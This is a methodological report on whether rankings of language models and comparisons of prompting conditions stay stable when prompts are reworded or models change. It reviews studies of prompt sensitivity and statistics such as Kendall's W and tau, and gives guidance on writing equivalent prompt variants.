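# Testing whether language model comparisons hold across prompts and across models

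## What it means for a comparison to hold across models and across prompts

Researchers score the text that large language models produce in response to a written instruction, or prompt, to compare models or ways of prompting them. Each score depends on both the model and the prompt, so a difference between models may shrink or reverse when someone rewords the prompt, and a difference between prompts may not appear in another model. Many studies vary only one of these, running several models on a single prompt or several prompts on a single model. Testing whether a result holds more generally requires varying both.

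Published work mostly discusses this as prompt sensitivity, ranking stability and variance components. This report uses two plainer terms. A finding has *model-independence* if it keeps its direction when the models change, and *prompt-independence* if it keeps its direction when someone rewords the prompt without changing the task. Keeping the same direction is a modest standard, because an effect can have the same direction in every model and still be eight times as large in one as in another.

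### Template, wording, item, run and score

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the remaining terms. The researchers asked twelve models for uses of a plastic bottle, a standard exercise in psychological tests of creativity. They wrote ten prompts and collected 100 answers from each model under each prompt, 12,000 in all. An automated system rated each idea for originality from 1 to 5, and each answer's score was the average rating of its ideas.

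The *prompt template* is the fixed instruction text, with a slot for whatever changes from case to case. The *item* is what goes into the slot. The only item here was the plastic bottle, but a larger study might add a brick and a newspaper, and a study of summarising might use a few hundred documents. A *run* is one generation from one model for one item under one template. Repeated runs differ because the model picks each successive piece of text partly at random. The *score* is the number that a human or automatic rater gives the result. The design is *crossed* because every model answered every prompt.

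A *wording*, or prompt variant, is one of several templates meant to set the same task in different words or layout. Only some of the ten prompts are wordings of one another. The first is a direct request, and three others make the same request with synonyms, in a different order, or with typing errors. Another prompt opens with "You are the most creative person on the planet". That opening is a *condition*, meaning a deliberate change of instruction whose effect the researchers wanted to measure.

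It is sometimes hard to tell whether a changed prompt is a new wording or a new condition. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) offers a usable rule that variants must keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method the same. One prompt that Haase and colleagues list as a minor variation may not qualify under this rule, because it forbids titles and colons and so changes the answer format.

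### Two kinds of comparison

A comparison between models, such as "A writes better summaries than B", holds across prompts if A stays ahead when the instruction to summarise is reworded for both models. It can hold across models only if A and B stand for kinds of model, because replacing a named model changes the claim. Haase and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen 3 235B, one of which reasons at length before it answers. The reasoning version scored higher on originality under all ten prompts, by 0.12 points on average, so for this pair the result is about as prompt-independent as the study could show. However, this is the study's only matched pair for testing the broader claim that reasoning makes models more original.

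A comparison between conditions is a claim such as "asking for a persona makes stories more original". Model-independence means that the persona also helps in other models, and prompt-independence means that it still helps when someone rewords the persona or the plain request that serves as the baseline. If a team finds that one persona text helps in five models, the claim is supported across models but untested across wordings, and adding more models would not test other wordings.

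In the plastic-bottle study, the persona prompt beat the direct request in all twelve models, with gains ranging from 0.11 points for the plain version of Qwen 3 235B to 0.87 for Grok 4.1. The study used only one persona text, however, so the data don't show whether another would have done as well. It did test several wordings of the direct request. Against the version with synonyms, the persona prompt scored slightly lower in the plain Qwen model, 3.50 to 3.55, and so won in eleven of the twelve models. Part of the reason may be that the rewritten request also asks for ideas "that go beyond typical uses", which itself encourages originality.

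Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, points out that models are not independent of each other, since developers train them on similar data and sometimes on the output of older models. Some also share a developer. Of the twelve models in the plastic-bottle study, three come from OpenAI and two each from Google and Alibaba. Agreement among the twelve is evidence, but somewhat weaker evidence than agreement among twelve unrelated systems would be.

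*Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (2025) compares prompting styles for personalised recommendation with one regression over all the models. It treats a style as better than the baseline if its estimated effect is positive and statistically significant, and three styles met this criterion, including one called Rephrase. Averaging over models like this is a sensible way to look for prompts that work in general. But a style with a positive average effect can still make results worse for a particular model, so a claim of model-independence also needs separate results for each model.

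### A harder wording and a wording that favours one model

A hypothetical example shows how a comparison between models can go wrong. Two models, A and B, summarize the same documents using two prompt templates for the same task, and a rater scores the summaries out of 100.

| | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 70 | 64 | +6 |
| Template 2 | 61 | 67 | −6 |
| Average | 65.5 | 65.5 | 0 |

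A team that used only template 1 would report that A is better by six points, while a team that used only template 2 would report that A is worse by six points. Both results would be correct for the template used, so each team's conclusion should name its template.

The two models average 67 under template 1 and 64 under template 2, so template 2 is harder overall. If that were the only difference between the rows, both models would lose three points. A would fall to 67 and B to 61, and A would keep its six-point lead. A template that is harder by the same amount for every model lowers the scores but doesn't change the comparison.

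The rest is a *model-by-prompt interaction*, the part of a score that depends on the particular pairing of model and wording after the average effect of each is removed. In symbols, the average score of model *m* under wording *p* is

$$Y_{mp} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp}$$

where μ is the overall average, α the effect of the model, β the effect of the wording and (αβ) the interaction. In the table μ is 65.5, both model effects are zero, and the wording effects are +1.5 for template 1 and −1.5 for template 2. The interaction is +3 for A with template 1 and for B with template 2, and −3 for the other two pairings. Subtracting B's score from A's under the same wording gives

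$$Y_{Ap} - Y_{Bp} = (\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + \left[(\alpha\beta)_{Ap} - (\alpha\beta)_{Bp}\right]$$

and β has dropped out. That is why general difficulty cannot reverse a ranking and an interaction can. It need not do so. Had template 2 given A 66 and B 64, there would still be an interaction, because the gap would have narrowed from six points to two, but A would lead under both templates. A reversal requires the bracketed term to outweigh the average difference between the models and to point the other way.

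The same reasoning applies to a comparison between conditions. The claim that a persona makes models more original is weakened by a model that becomes less original with one, but not by a model that scores low both with and without it. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, make the general point for psychology experiments. When every condition uses the same test materials, differences in the materials' overall level do not add to the uncertainty of the comparison, but differences in how much the condition affects the results for each one do.

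Such interactions occur in real data. In the plastic-bottle study, GPT 5.1 led Grok 4.1 under the direct request, 3.62 to 3.52, but trailed it under the persona prompt, 4.25 to 4.39. Haase and colleagues attribute 12.07 per cent of the variance in originality to the pairing of model and prompt. Their prompts include deliberate changes of instruction, so the figure is little guide to how often rewording alone changes the ranking of models, which would need to be measured separately.

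### The fixed-effect fallacy

Generalizing from one template is a case of an error that psychologists have known about for half a century. Clark described it in 1973 in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, a critique of the statistics then common in language research. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), which applies the idea to claims about GPT-4, explains it with an example. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether people spell nouns better than verbs. She picks some of each, tests many people, and finds a significant difference. Her statistics account for variation between people but not between words, so she has shown a difference only for the nouns and verbs on her list. Another experimenter with a different list may get a different result.

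In statistical terms, she has treated a random factor as fixed. A factor is *fixed* if the conclusion is only about the values used in the study, and *random* if those values stand for a larger set that the researcher could equally have used. The prompt is fixed if the claim is about one exact template, such as the one built into a company's product, and random if the claim is that A summarises better than B. The fallacy is to make the second claim with an analysis that supports only the first. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, showed that analyses which ignore one of the random factors are substantially biased. In a later review, Judd and colleagues describe the typical result as a seriously inflated rate of false positives.

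Collecting more data under a single template does little to resolve an uncertain result, as the variance components from the plastic-bottle study show. Once a prompt's general difficulty is set aside, one model's score under that prompt can differ from the model's average over all prompts because of two components: the interaction between model and prompt, at 12.07 per cent of total variance, and the variation between runs, at 10.56 per cent. With a single run, they add up to 22.63 per cent. A hundred runs under the same prompt divide only the second component by 100, which gives a total of 12.18 per cent, and no number of further runs can bring it below 12.07. Spreading the same hundred runs evenly over ten prompts reduces both components, and the total falls to about 1.3 per cent. The interaction is probably smaller among true rewordings than among these ten prompts, but the same arithmetic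 applies.

Adding items runs into the same limit. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) gives an extreme case using probes, which are measurements taken from a model's internal activity. It reports a coefficient between 0 and 1 for how well the differences between models would carry over to other prompt texts and other items. With one prompt text and one sample of items, the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompt texts would raise it to 0.541, because the interaction of models with prompt texts was 13.4 times as large as their interaction with items. Scores for generated text may well carry over better, but the ratio of the two interactions has to be measured for each task.

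Testing more items under one template can even make a wrong conclusion more likely, if the template happens to suit the weaker model. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, discuss an analogous problem in experiments on whether jurors find children or adults more credible as witnesses. Researchers had reached contradictory answers, typically after filming one child and one adult reading the same script. When Wells and two colleagues filmed 14 witnesses in each age group, the differences within a group greatly exceeded the differences between groups, so the earlier results had depended on which witnesses were filmed. Wells and Windschitl put the functional sample size of such an experiment at one, however many jurors take part. They add that if the chosen pair happens to run against the true difference, adding jurors makes a significant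 result in the wrong direction more likely.

Wells and Windschitl also point out that using the same single example in every condition limits how far the result generalises, while using a different single example for each condition mixes up the example's peculiarities with the condition itself. A comparison between models under a shared template has the first, milder problem, since A and B received the same instruction. A comparison between one persona text and one plain request has the second, more serious problem. For example, the persona prompt in the plastic-bottle study also tells the model that people come to it when nobody else can find a fresh idea, so the gain may come from the persona or from the hint that fresh ideas are wanted. Separating the two would require further persona texts without the hint.

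Nobody draws prompts at random from a defined population, so one may object to treating them as a random factor. Wells and Windschitl discuss the same problem in psychology. They concede that the population is often impossible to define and that no formula gives the right number of examples, but they still consider the analysis appropriate when the examples were not randomly sampled. They add that a single example can be acceptable if there is evidence or a reasoned argument that it is typical. The same standard seems right for prompts, and under it anyone who used one template has to explain why others would have given the same answer.

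To check a comparison fully, an analyst first states a claim that includes a direction, writes several wordings of each template that all set the same task, and chooses a scoring method before seeing the results. Every model then answers the same items under every wording, over repeated runs. The analyst examines the average difference and the differences under each wording and in each model, and estimates how much of the variation comes from the pairing of model and prompt. The conclusion names the models and the range of wordings over which the direction held.

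## How far model rankings move when the prompt is reworded

Several studies have measured how often rewording the prompt alone changes the order of models, mostly on tasks with a right answer. Their results suggest that one template is enough when the claim is only about that template, and usually enough to tell a strong model from a weak one. One template is not enough to rank models that score within a few points of each other, and on some tasks rewording has reversed much larger leads.

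### Changing only the layout

The earliest of these studies, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), kept the wording of the instruction and varied the separators, spaces, capital letters and list numbering in prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. It tested the open models LLaMA-2 and Falcon as well as OpenAI's GPT-3.5. With ten layouts per task, the median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 accuracy points, and for LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76. In one task, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4 to 83 per cent.

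How well a layout worked for one model predicted little about how well it worked for another, so these gaps can change which model leads. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B with LLaMA-2-70B, and LLaMA-2-7B with Falcon-7B. For both pairs, when one model led by at least two points, there was a 14 per cent probability that the other would lead by at least two points under a different layout. In 76 per cent of the reversals between LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items, so sampling noise does not explain most of them. The figure was 47 per cent for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B.

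### Hundreds of paraphrases for each task

*State of What Art?*, by Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), is the founding study of how rewording affects rankings. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks from three benchmarks, using about 6.5 million test instances. For 25 of the tasks, they had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the original instruction and checked the results by hand. This left about 240 wordings per task in LMENTRY, a benchmark of simple language exercises such as writing a word without a given letter. BIG-bench Hard, a set of problems on which earlier models scored below the average person, had about 175 per task. They tested each wording on 100 items.

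To measure how well many wordings agree on the order of the models, the team used Kendall's *W*. Each of *m* wordings ranks *n* models, and $R_i$ is the sum of the ranks that model *i* receives:

$$W = \frac{S}{S_{\max}}, \qquad S = \sum_{i}(R_i - \bar{R})^2, \qquad S_{\max} = \frac{m^2\,n\,(n^2-1)}{12}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average of the rank sums, *S* measures how far apart the sums lie, and $S_{\max}$ is the largest value that *S* can take. If every wording gives the same order, the best model collects only first places and the worst only last places, so the sums lie as far apart as possible and *W* is 1. If the orders have nothing in common, all models end up with similar sums and *W* is close to 0. In the hypothetical example with two templates, A and B each came first once and second once. Both have a rank sum of 3, and *W* is exactly 0.

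With many wordings and no ties, *W* is close to the average Spearman correlation (the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed on ranks) between the model rankings from two wordings. For $m$ wordings, that average is $(mW-1)/(m-1)$, which is almost the same as *W* when $m$ is 240.

Kendall's tau compares two wordings at a time. The calculation goes through every pair of models and checks whether both wordings put the pair in the same order:

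$$\tau_b = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}}$$

Here *P* is the number of pairs in the same order, *Q* the number in opposite orders, *T* the number tied only under the first wording and *U* the number tied only under the second. Tau runs from −1, when the second ranking reverses the first, to 1, when the two are identical. Without ties, the share of pairs that change order is $(1-\tau)/2$, so a tau of 0.8 means that one pair in ten changes order.

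On the ten LMENTRY tasks, *W* ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. On the fifteen BIG-bench Hard tasks, where the team tested only the 11 largest open models, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. Two randomly chosen wordings would therefore produce only loosely similar model rankings on LMENTRY, and fairly similar ones on BIG-bench Hard.

On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of wordings had a negative tau, meaning that the two wordings disagreed about more pairs of models than they agreed on. This criterion is easy to meet, since 240 wordings form 28,680 pairs and only one needs a negative tau. Still, an unlucky choice of template can greatly change a model's rank. On one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp came first under one wording and ninth under another.

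The same rewording can affect even closely related models in opposite ways. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in instructions such as "Write a word that excludes the letter" lowered Flan-T5-large's score by an average of 28 percentage points. It raised the score of Flan-T5-XL, a larger model from the same family, by 46 points.

These figures probably overstate what a similar study would find today. The 16 open models in the main test, with between 80 million and 15 billion parameters, are small and old by current standards. The team also chose the ten LMENTRY tasks with the lowest published scores, expecting harder tasks to separate the models better. With 100 items, the standard error of an accuracy near 50 per cent is five percentage points, so some of the disagreement about closely matched models is probably noise. Mizrahi and colleagues also report that performance differed significantly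 between wordings on 21 of the 25 tasks, but this shows only that some wordings are harder than others, which does not by itself change how the models rank.

Model rankings also changed with the wording in a smaller test of four OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, on LMENTRY. The ranking under the benchmark's own templates matched the ranking by average score across the paraphrases on only five of the ten tasks.

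### Why a template can suit one model

A model's training data may include a benchmark's template or something close to it. Mizrahi and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues, who found that models do better on instructions they were trained on than on new paraphrases written by people. If only one of two models was trained on a benchmark's template, using that template gives that model an advantage.

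To test whether leaked paraphrases explained their results, Mizrahi and colleagues tested the models on 14 more tasks, using human-written paraphrases that Sun's team had produced after the models were trained. The rankings still disagreed, with *W* between 0.32 and 0.91. Leakage therefore cannot be the whole cause, though the models may still have been more familiar with some phrasings than with others. LMENTRY's own templates did favour some models. With them, Alpaca-13B scored more than one standard deviation above its average over the paraphrases on seven of the ten tasks, while Flan-T5-XXL did so on none.

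A template can also require an answer in a form that some models fail to produce. Sclar and colleagues tested this by counting how often a model's output matched any valid option, right or wrong. Across layouts and tasks, the correlation between this share and accuracy was 0.64 to 0.76 for LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, and above 0.93 for the Falcon models. The layouts on which the Falcon models scored badly were mostly those that led them to give no valid answer.

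But invalid answers cannot fully explain the sensitivity. The 7.5-point median and the reversals between models came from a scoring method that compares only the probabilities of the valid options, so no model could give an invalid answer. When Sclar and colleagues scored the generated text instead, the median gap between layouts rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model, which suggests that the scoring method accounts for some of the sensitivity.

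Finally, a team may tune a template on one model, A, and then apply it to all the others. In the notation of the previous section, choosing the template on which A scores highest tends to select a high β, which also raises B's score, and a high (αβ) for A, which does not. The weak correlation between models in the layout study makes an advantage for A likely, but this is an inference. A direct test would tune a template on each model and then run every model on every tuned template.

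### Results from 2025 and 2026

Rewording a prompt can change individual answers a great deal even when its average effect is small. For the Wharton School report *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each question from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, 100 times per prompt. They compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". The share of correct answers to a single question differed by up to 60 percentage points, in either direction, but the differences balanced out over the whole set.

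With 100 repetitions, differences of that size are not random variation between runs. The result is reassuring for a comparison that uses hundreds of items, but less so for a study of generated text with three story premises, where such effects are unlikely to cancel out.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on original and reworded versions of three benchmarks. One set of rewordings replaced words with synonyms, and another changed sentence structure, for instance from active to passive. The team reworded the test items rather than the template, so the study is only indirect evidence about the choice of template.

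On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average but barely changed the ranking of models (tau = 0.98 between the original and new rankings). Most models lost between seven and ten points, much as they would under a template that was harder for all of them. Some of the loss may come from synonyms that changed a question's meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, became "Ladder of necessities".

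Rankings moved somewhat more on the other two benchmarks. On SQuAD, where models find answers in Wikipedia passages, tau was 0.93 with synonyms and 0.87 with rearranged sentences. On AMEGA, where models write free-text answers to clinical questions and an LLM judge scores them against guidelines, tau was 0.89 with synonyms and 0.87 with rearranged sentences. With 23 models, a tau of 0.87 means about 16 of the 253 pairs of models changed order. The largest moves that Kostić and colleagues mention are modest, such as GPT-OSS-120b's rise from 14th to 9th place on SQuAD with rearranged sentences.

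The German public-sector benchmark *MÖVE* (2026) is closer to a typical comparison of generated text, because the models write summaries, answer questions and extract topics from documents. *MÖVE* tested 15 models with three versions of the prompt. Tau averaged 0.615, so roughly one pair of models in five changed order. Some models moved by as many as ten places, but the top and bottom groups stayed stable.

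However, many neighbours in this ranking were nearly tied to begin with. In question answering, the full benchmark of 39 models could not separate the leader from 15 others, and only 5.3 per cent of neighbouring models had confidence intervals that did not overlap. A model can therefore fall several places with hardly any change in its score. Several of the scores also depend on an LLM judge, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives evidence that rewording a judge prompt can also reorder models.

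*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied 15 changes to the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks. The changes ranged from typos and stray quotation marks to full paraphrases, and a single one altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63 per cent of cases. That figure makes the rankings look less stable than they are, because even a swap of two adjacent models counts as a change, though such a swap leaves a Spearman correlation of 0.94 between the old and new rankings.

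When the prompts contained no worked examples, the average correlation with the original ranking was between 0.84 and 0.89 for the three kinds of paraphrase, equivalent to two or three swaps between adjacent models. It fell to 0.67 when the researchers put five quotation marks before and after the text, and to 0.63 when they added blank lines there. Few people would write a template with that many quotation marks, so the paraphrase figures are the better guide to ordinary rewording.

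In accuracy averaged over the six benchmarks, the only change in ranking under each of the three paraphrases was that Llama 3.1 70B overtook Llama 3.3 70B, which had led it by 1.7 points. Claude Opus 4.5 led GPT-5, the other commercial model, under the original prompts and all 15 changes to them, but its lead varied from 2.7 points to almost 10. The claim that Claude did better on these benchmarks therefore holds under all the rewordings, but the claim that it did better by five points does not.

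Much larger leads reversed on GSM8K, a set of school math problems for which the models write out solutions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the open-weight models.

| Change to the prompt | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen minus Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 53.8 | +11.3 |
| Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | 50.2 | 50.5 | −0.4 |
| Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the text | 20.5 | 49.2 | −28.8 |
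| Added persona, emotional phrase or explanation | 53.7 | 65.6 | −11.9 |

The last row mixes rewording with new conditions, because a persona or an emotional phrase adds content to the instruction. In the third row, only the layout changes, yet Qwen goes from 11 points ahead to 29 points behind. Romanou and colleagues saw no obvious problems with the form of Qwen's answers, so they infer that its reasoning is unstable.

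The cause is clearer in their coding test, HumanEval. When the prompt contained split or misspelt words, the models copied the errors into their programs, which then failed to run. Qwen's score fell from 37 to 1 per cent and Llama's from 48 to 2. The change to the prompt ruined both models' output, so these scores are little help in judging which one writes better code.

The position of the instruction also affects models unevenly. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested 15 open-weight models of one to eight billion parameters under five prompt variants, with 500 examples for each combination of model, task and variant. For the five models in their main analysis, they compared a template that puts the instruction before the text with three that keep it next to the question. The instruction-first template lowered every model's accuracy by between 6 and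 47 percentage points on two tasks with short inputs, classifying news items by topic (AG News) and judging the sentiment of single sentences (SST-2). It made little difference on two reasoning benchmarks.

Karmakar and Chatterjee report accuracy losses but not changes in ranking, though their accuracy figures show that the rankings changed a lot. On SST-2, Gemma-3-4B fell from first of the five models to fourth as its accuracy dropped from 92 to 49 per cent, while Llama-3.2-3B rose from last to third. Tau between the two rankings is 0.2. On AG News it is 0.6, and Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini keep the first two places. The researchers suggest that models may continue a short text instead of classifying it when the text is far from its instruction, but they did not test this.

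### Whether newer and larger models are steadier

Paraphrasing seems to do less harm to recent models than it did in 2024. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues found that the most damaging paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 0.4 points, the Qwen3 models' scores by about one point or less, and GPT-5's by 5.7 points. Mizrahi and colleagues had found that changing a single word could move scores by tens of points. The comparison is loose because they reworded instructions for word exercises, while Brittlebench reworded exam questions. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may not reflect normal use. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are no longer among the strongest models available.

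Recent models remain sensitive to other changes. In Brittlebench, the worst word-level change, usually typos or irregular spacing, lowered the scores of all eight models by between 6 and 10 points. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.4. Asking Claude to reason step by step raised its accuracy but reduced its average loss from the most damaging word-level changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

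A model's size is a poor guide to how sensitive it is to rewording. Among ten models of up to eight billion parameters, Karmakar and Chatterjee found correlations between size and sensitivity from −0.24 to 0.47 depending on the task, none of them significant. Ten models are too few to detect a moderate relationship, but they are enough to show that a smaller model can be much less sensitive than a larger one. On SST-2, the gap between the best and worst prompt variants was 8 points for Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and 50 points for Mistral-7B, which is almost twice as large.

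Kostić and colleagues covered a much wider range of sizes, from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, and found that the relationship between size and loss depends on the task. When prompts were reworded with synonyms, larger models lost less on SQuAD and AMEGA but more on MMLU, where the correlation between size and loss was 0.84. The MMLU result may be weak evidence about steadiness, because the smallest models scored close to chance and could hardly drop further. Among models well above chance, size hardly mattered, with Qwen3 4B losing 9.7 points and Qwen3 235B losing 9.4.

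Models with steadier scores do not necessarily have a steadier ranking. The order depends on how differently rewording affects each model's score, relative to the gaps between models, and the gaps at the top are often small. The two Llama 70B models changed places under paraphrases that moved neither model's score by more than 2.4 points.

### When one template is enough

A company that has built a prompt template into its product can find the best model for that template by testing with it alone. Sclar and colleagues also accept this for anyone building a system around a language model. If the company rewrites the prompt, it has to repeat the test.

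A lead under one template supports a general claim that model A does a task better than model B only if the lead is large compared with how much rewording changes the gap between them. No fixed number of points is enough for every task. A 4.7-point lead held under 15 changes to exam questions, while moving the instruction turned Gemma-3-4B's 8-point lead over Llama-3.2-3B on SST-2 into a 13-point deficit. There is less evidence on long generated text, since most of these studies scored short answers as right or wrong.

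A team that has the resources to run only one template in its main experiment can still test a few other wordings on a small part of the items. If the gap between the models barely changes across wordings and is several times as large as those changes, using a single template is defensible.

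## Writing prompt variants that set the same task

A test of prompt-independence supports claims only about wordings like the ones it used. Almost any finding will look stable if the wordings are nearly identical, and a finding may look unstable for reasons unrelated to phrasing if some of them set a different task. The wordings should therefore suit the claim. For a claim about how well models summarise documents for office workers, the set should contain requests that office workers might type, perhaps with a few typos. For a claim about a benchmark, it should contain templates that other researchers could reasonably have written.

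### Which changes keep the task the same

*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of model answers to reworded questions, calls two prompts intent-preserving if their writers meant them to convey the same thing. Under a stricter test for generated text, two instructions set the same task if any text that fully satisfies one would also fully satisfy the other.

"Write a short story" and "Compose a short story" pass this test. "Write a vivid short story" does not, because a spare, understated story would satisfy the first two prompts but not this one. The word "vivid" also gives the model a hint about what the raters may reward. A study that includes the word measures how vivid a model can make its stories on request rather than how vivid they are by default, and a model could do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

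Haase and colleagues' synonym version of the plastic-bottle request similarly adds a request for "inventive, unusual, or imaginative ideas". It raised originality in all twelve models, from 3.49 to 3.63 on average. With typing errors in the prompt, the average was 3.48, and no model's score changed by more than 0.05. Another prompt was supposed to change only the order of the information, but it also includes an instruction to focus on "inventive, surprising, or resourceful purposes", and originality rose in eleven of the twelve models. Counting the synonym and reordered prompts as rewordings would overestimate how much phrasing matters.

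The table applies the same test to the common kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Same task | New condition |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Synonyms or another sentence structure | A requirement added or dropped, such as "vivid" |
| Punctuation and layout | Different colons, capitals or line breaks | Rarely, for instance if the item's boundaries become unclear |
| Order of information | The same content in another order | Content added or lost in the move |
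| Answer format | The same format described in other words | A different length or structure |
| Examples | Other examples of the same number and kind | Examples added or removed |
| Persona | The same persona in other words | A persona added or removed |
| Reasoning instruction | The same request to reason in other words | The request added or removed |

Changing the answer format can affect models differently. When Haase and colleagues forbade titles and colons, average originality hardly changed, but Gemini 3 Pro, which normally uses many colons, fell from 4.03 to 3.82, while GPT 5.2 rose from 3.50 to 3.65. Gemini's lead shrank from 0.53 points to 0.17. Solomon Messing, who proposed the rule for valid variants in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, advises treating a switch between direct answers and step-by-step reasoning as a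 separate factor. The switch can change how a program extracts the answer, and even what the test measures.

Researchers disagree about whether adding worked examples to a prompt changes the task. Habba and colleagues count a prompt with five examples and a prompt with none as intent-preserving variants. But in their own results, adding examples consistently made accuracy less sensitive to other changes in the prompt, which is a reason to treat the two kinds of prompt separately. In a set that mixes them, the measured sensitivity depends on how many of the prompts contain examples.

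A new condition needs its own set of wordings. To test whether a persona makes stories more original, a team could write four plain requests and four persona texts, then put each persona text in front of each request. The results would show whether any gain depends on the persona text, the request or the combination of the two.

### Changing several things at once

Changing one feature at a time tests only prompts close to the original. Habba and colleagues instead combined 13 phrasings of the instruction, six ways of labelling the answer options, seven separators, six orders of the options, and the presence or absence of examples, which gave 6,552 versions of each question. They tested five open-weight models with one to eight billion parameters on 7,800 multiple-choice questions.

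To isolate one kind of change, they averaged over all the others. If $D_1$ is the set of phrasings and $D_2$ to $D_n$ are the other features, the accuracy for phrasing $d_1$ is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{d_1} = \frac{1}{|D_2|\cdots|D_n|}\sum_{d_2 \in D_2}\cdots\sum_{d_n \in D_n}\mathrm{Acc}(d_1, d_2, \ldots, d_n)$$

where $|D_2|$ is the number of options for the second feature, and so on. Even after this averaging, Mistral 7B's accuracy differed by 8 points between phrasings. The models also preferred different layouts. OLMoE did best when Greek letters labelled the options, while for Mistral they were only the third-best choice.

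The widest range in the study was OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, which ran from 1 to 99 per cent depending on the prompt. One of the six option orders always puts the correct answer first, so a model that favours the first option whatever it contains would score well with that order. Part of the range may therefore reflect the position of the answer. Shuffling the options separately for each question would avoid this problem.

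A team comparing generated text can vary the phrasing, the headings and separators, and whether the instruction comes before or after the document, although it has no answer options to reorder. It can give each paraphrase a randomly chosen layout instead of testing every combination. This covers a wide range of prompts with few templates, but the team then can't separate the effect of a paraphrase from that of its layout.

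### How much the prompt should specify

In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the prompt sensitivity found in earlier studies comes from prompts that barely state the task. They compared ten minimal prompts with ten full instructions on each of seven datasets, using five models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. For film reviews, one minimal prompt is the review followed by "My feedback to the film is". A full instruction tells the model to determine the sentiment and answer only "negative" or "positive". On multiple-choice questions, the spread in accuracy averaged 2 to 3 points among full instructions and 20 to 30 points among minimal prompts.

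Part of that difference probably comes from how the researchers built the two sets, since the full instructions are more alike than the minimal prompts. All ten full instructions for multiple-choice questions ask for the letter alone, while the minimal prompts range from the bare question to the question followed by "Everything points to".

On AG News, full instructions did worse than minimal prompts for every model. Pecher and colleagues suspect a peculiarity of the dataset. Another possible cause is that they put the full instructions before the text, which lowered accuracy on the same dataset in Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests. Full instructions worked most consistently when combined with two examples per category and used with models trained to follow instructions.

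*MÖVE* provides similar evidence for generated text. Its three prompts differ in how specific they are, and the more specific ones produced higher average scores on all three measures. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 across the prompts, about 14 per cent of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Some of the changes in ranking may therefore come from the extra information in the longer prompts.

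If a prompt asks for a summary without specifying the length or the intended reader, each model follows its own defaults, and a rater who likes long summaries will favour the model that writes more. Specifying both removes that advantage, but the result then applies only to summaries of that kind. Either choice is defensible if it is the same in every variant of the prompt.

### Producing and checking the wordings

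One way to keep prompt variants equivalent is to fix the part of the template that specifies the answer format, the length and anything else the score depends on, and vary only the rest. Most prompts in the plastic-bottle study end with the same instructions to return a list of one-line ideas in JSON, a standard data format.

Two or three people then write a few seed templates independently, and a language model produces more from them. A model that takes part in the comparison is a poor choice for this job, because its paraphrases may suit it better than its rivals. Mizrahi and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in three ways:

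- **Rephrasing:** the model rewords a seed template.
- **Describing first:** in a single call, the model describes the task and then writes new templates for it.
- **Separate calls:** one call produces the description, a second derives an instruction from sample inputs and outputs, and a third turns the result into a template.

One member of the team checked every template for coherence and relevance to the task. The table shows the percentage that passed.

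| Method | LMENTRY | BIG-bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 88.5 | 85.4 |
| Describing first | 96.0 | 81.3 |
| Separate calls | 78.8 | 85.9 |
| All templates | 90.0 | 84.5 |

No method was best on both benchmarks, so using more than one is reasonable. A second person checked 375 of the templates. On BIG-bench Hard, the two checkers agreed on about 92 per cent of the templates, but largely because both accepted most of them. Of the templates that at least one checker rejected, both rejected only about 37 per cent, compared with 66 per cent on LMENTRY. Two checkers who discuss their disagreements will therefore catch problems that one would miss.

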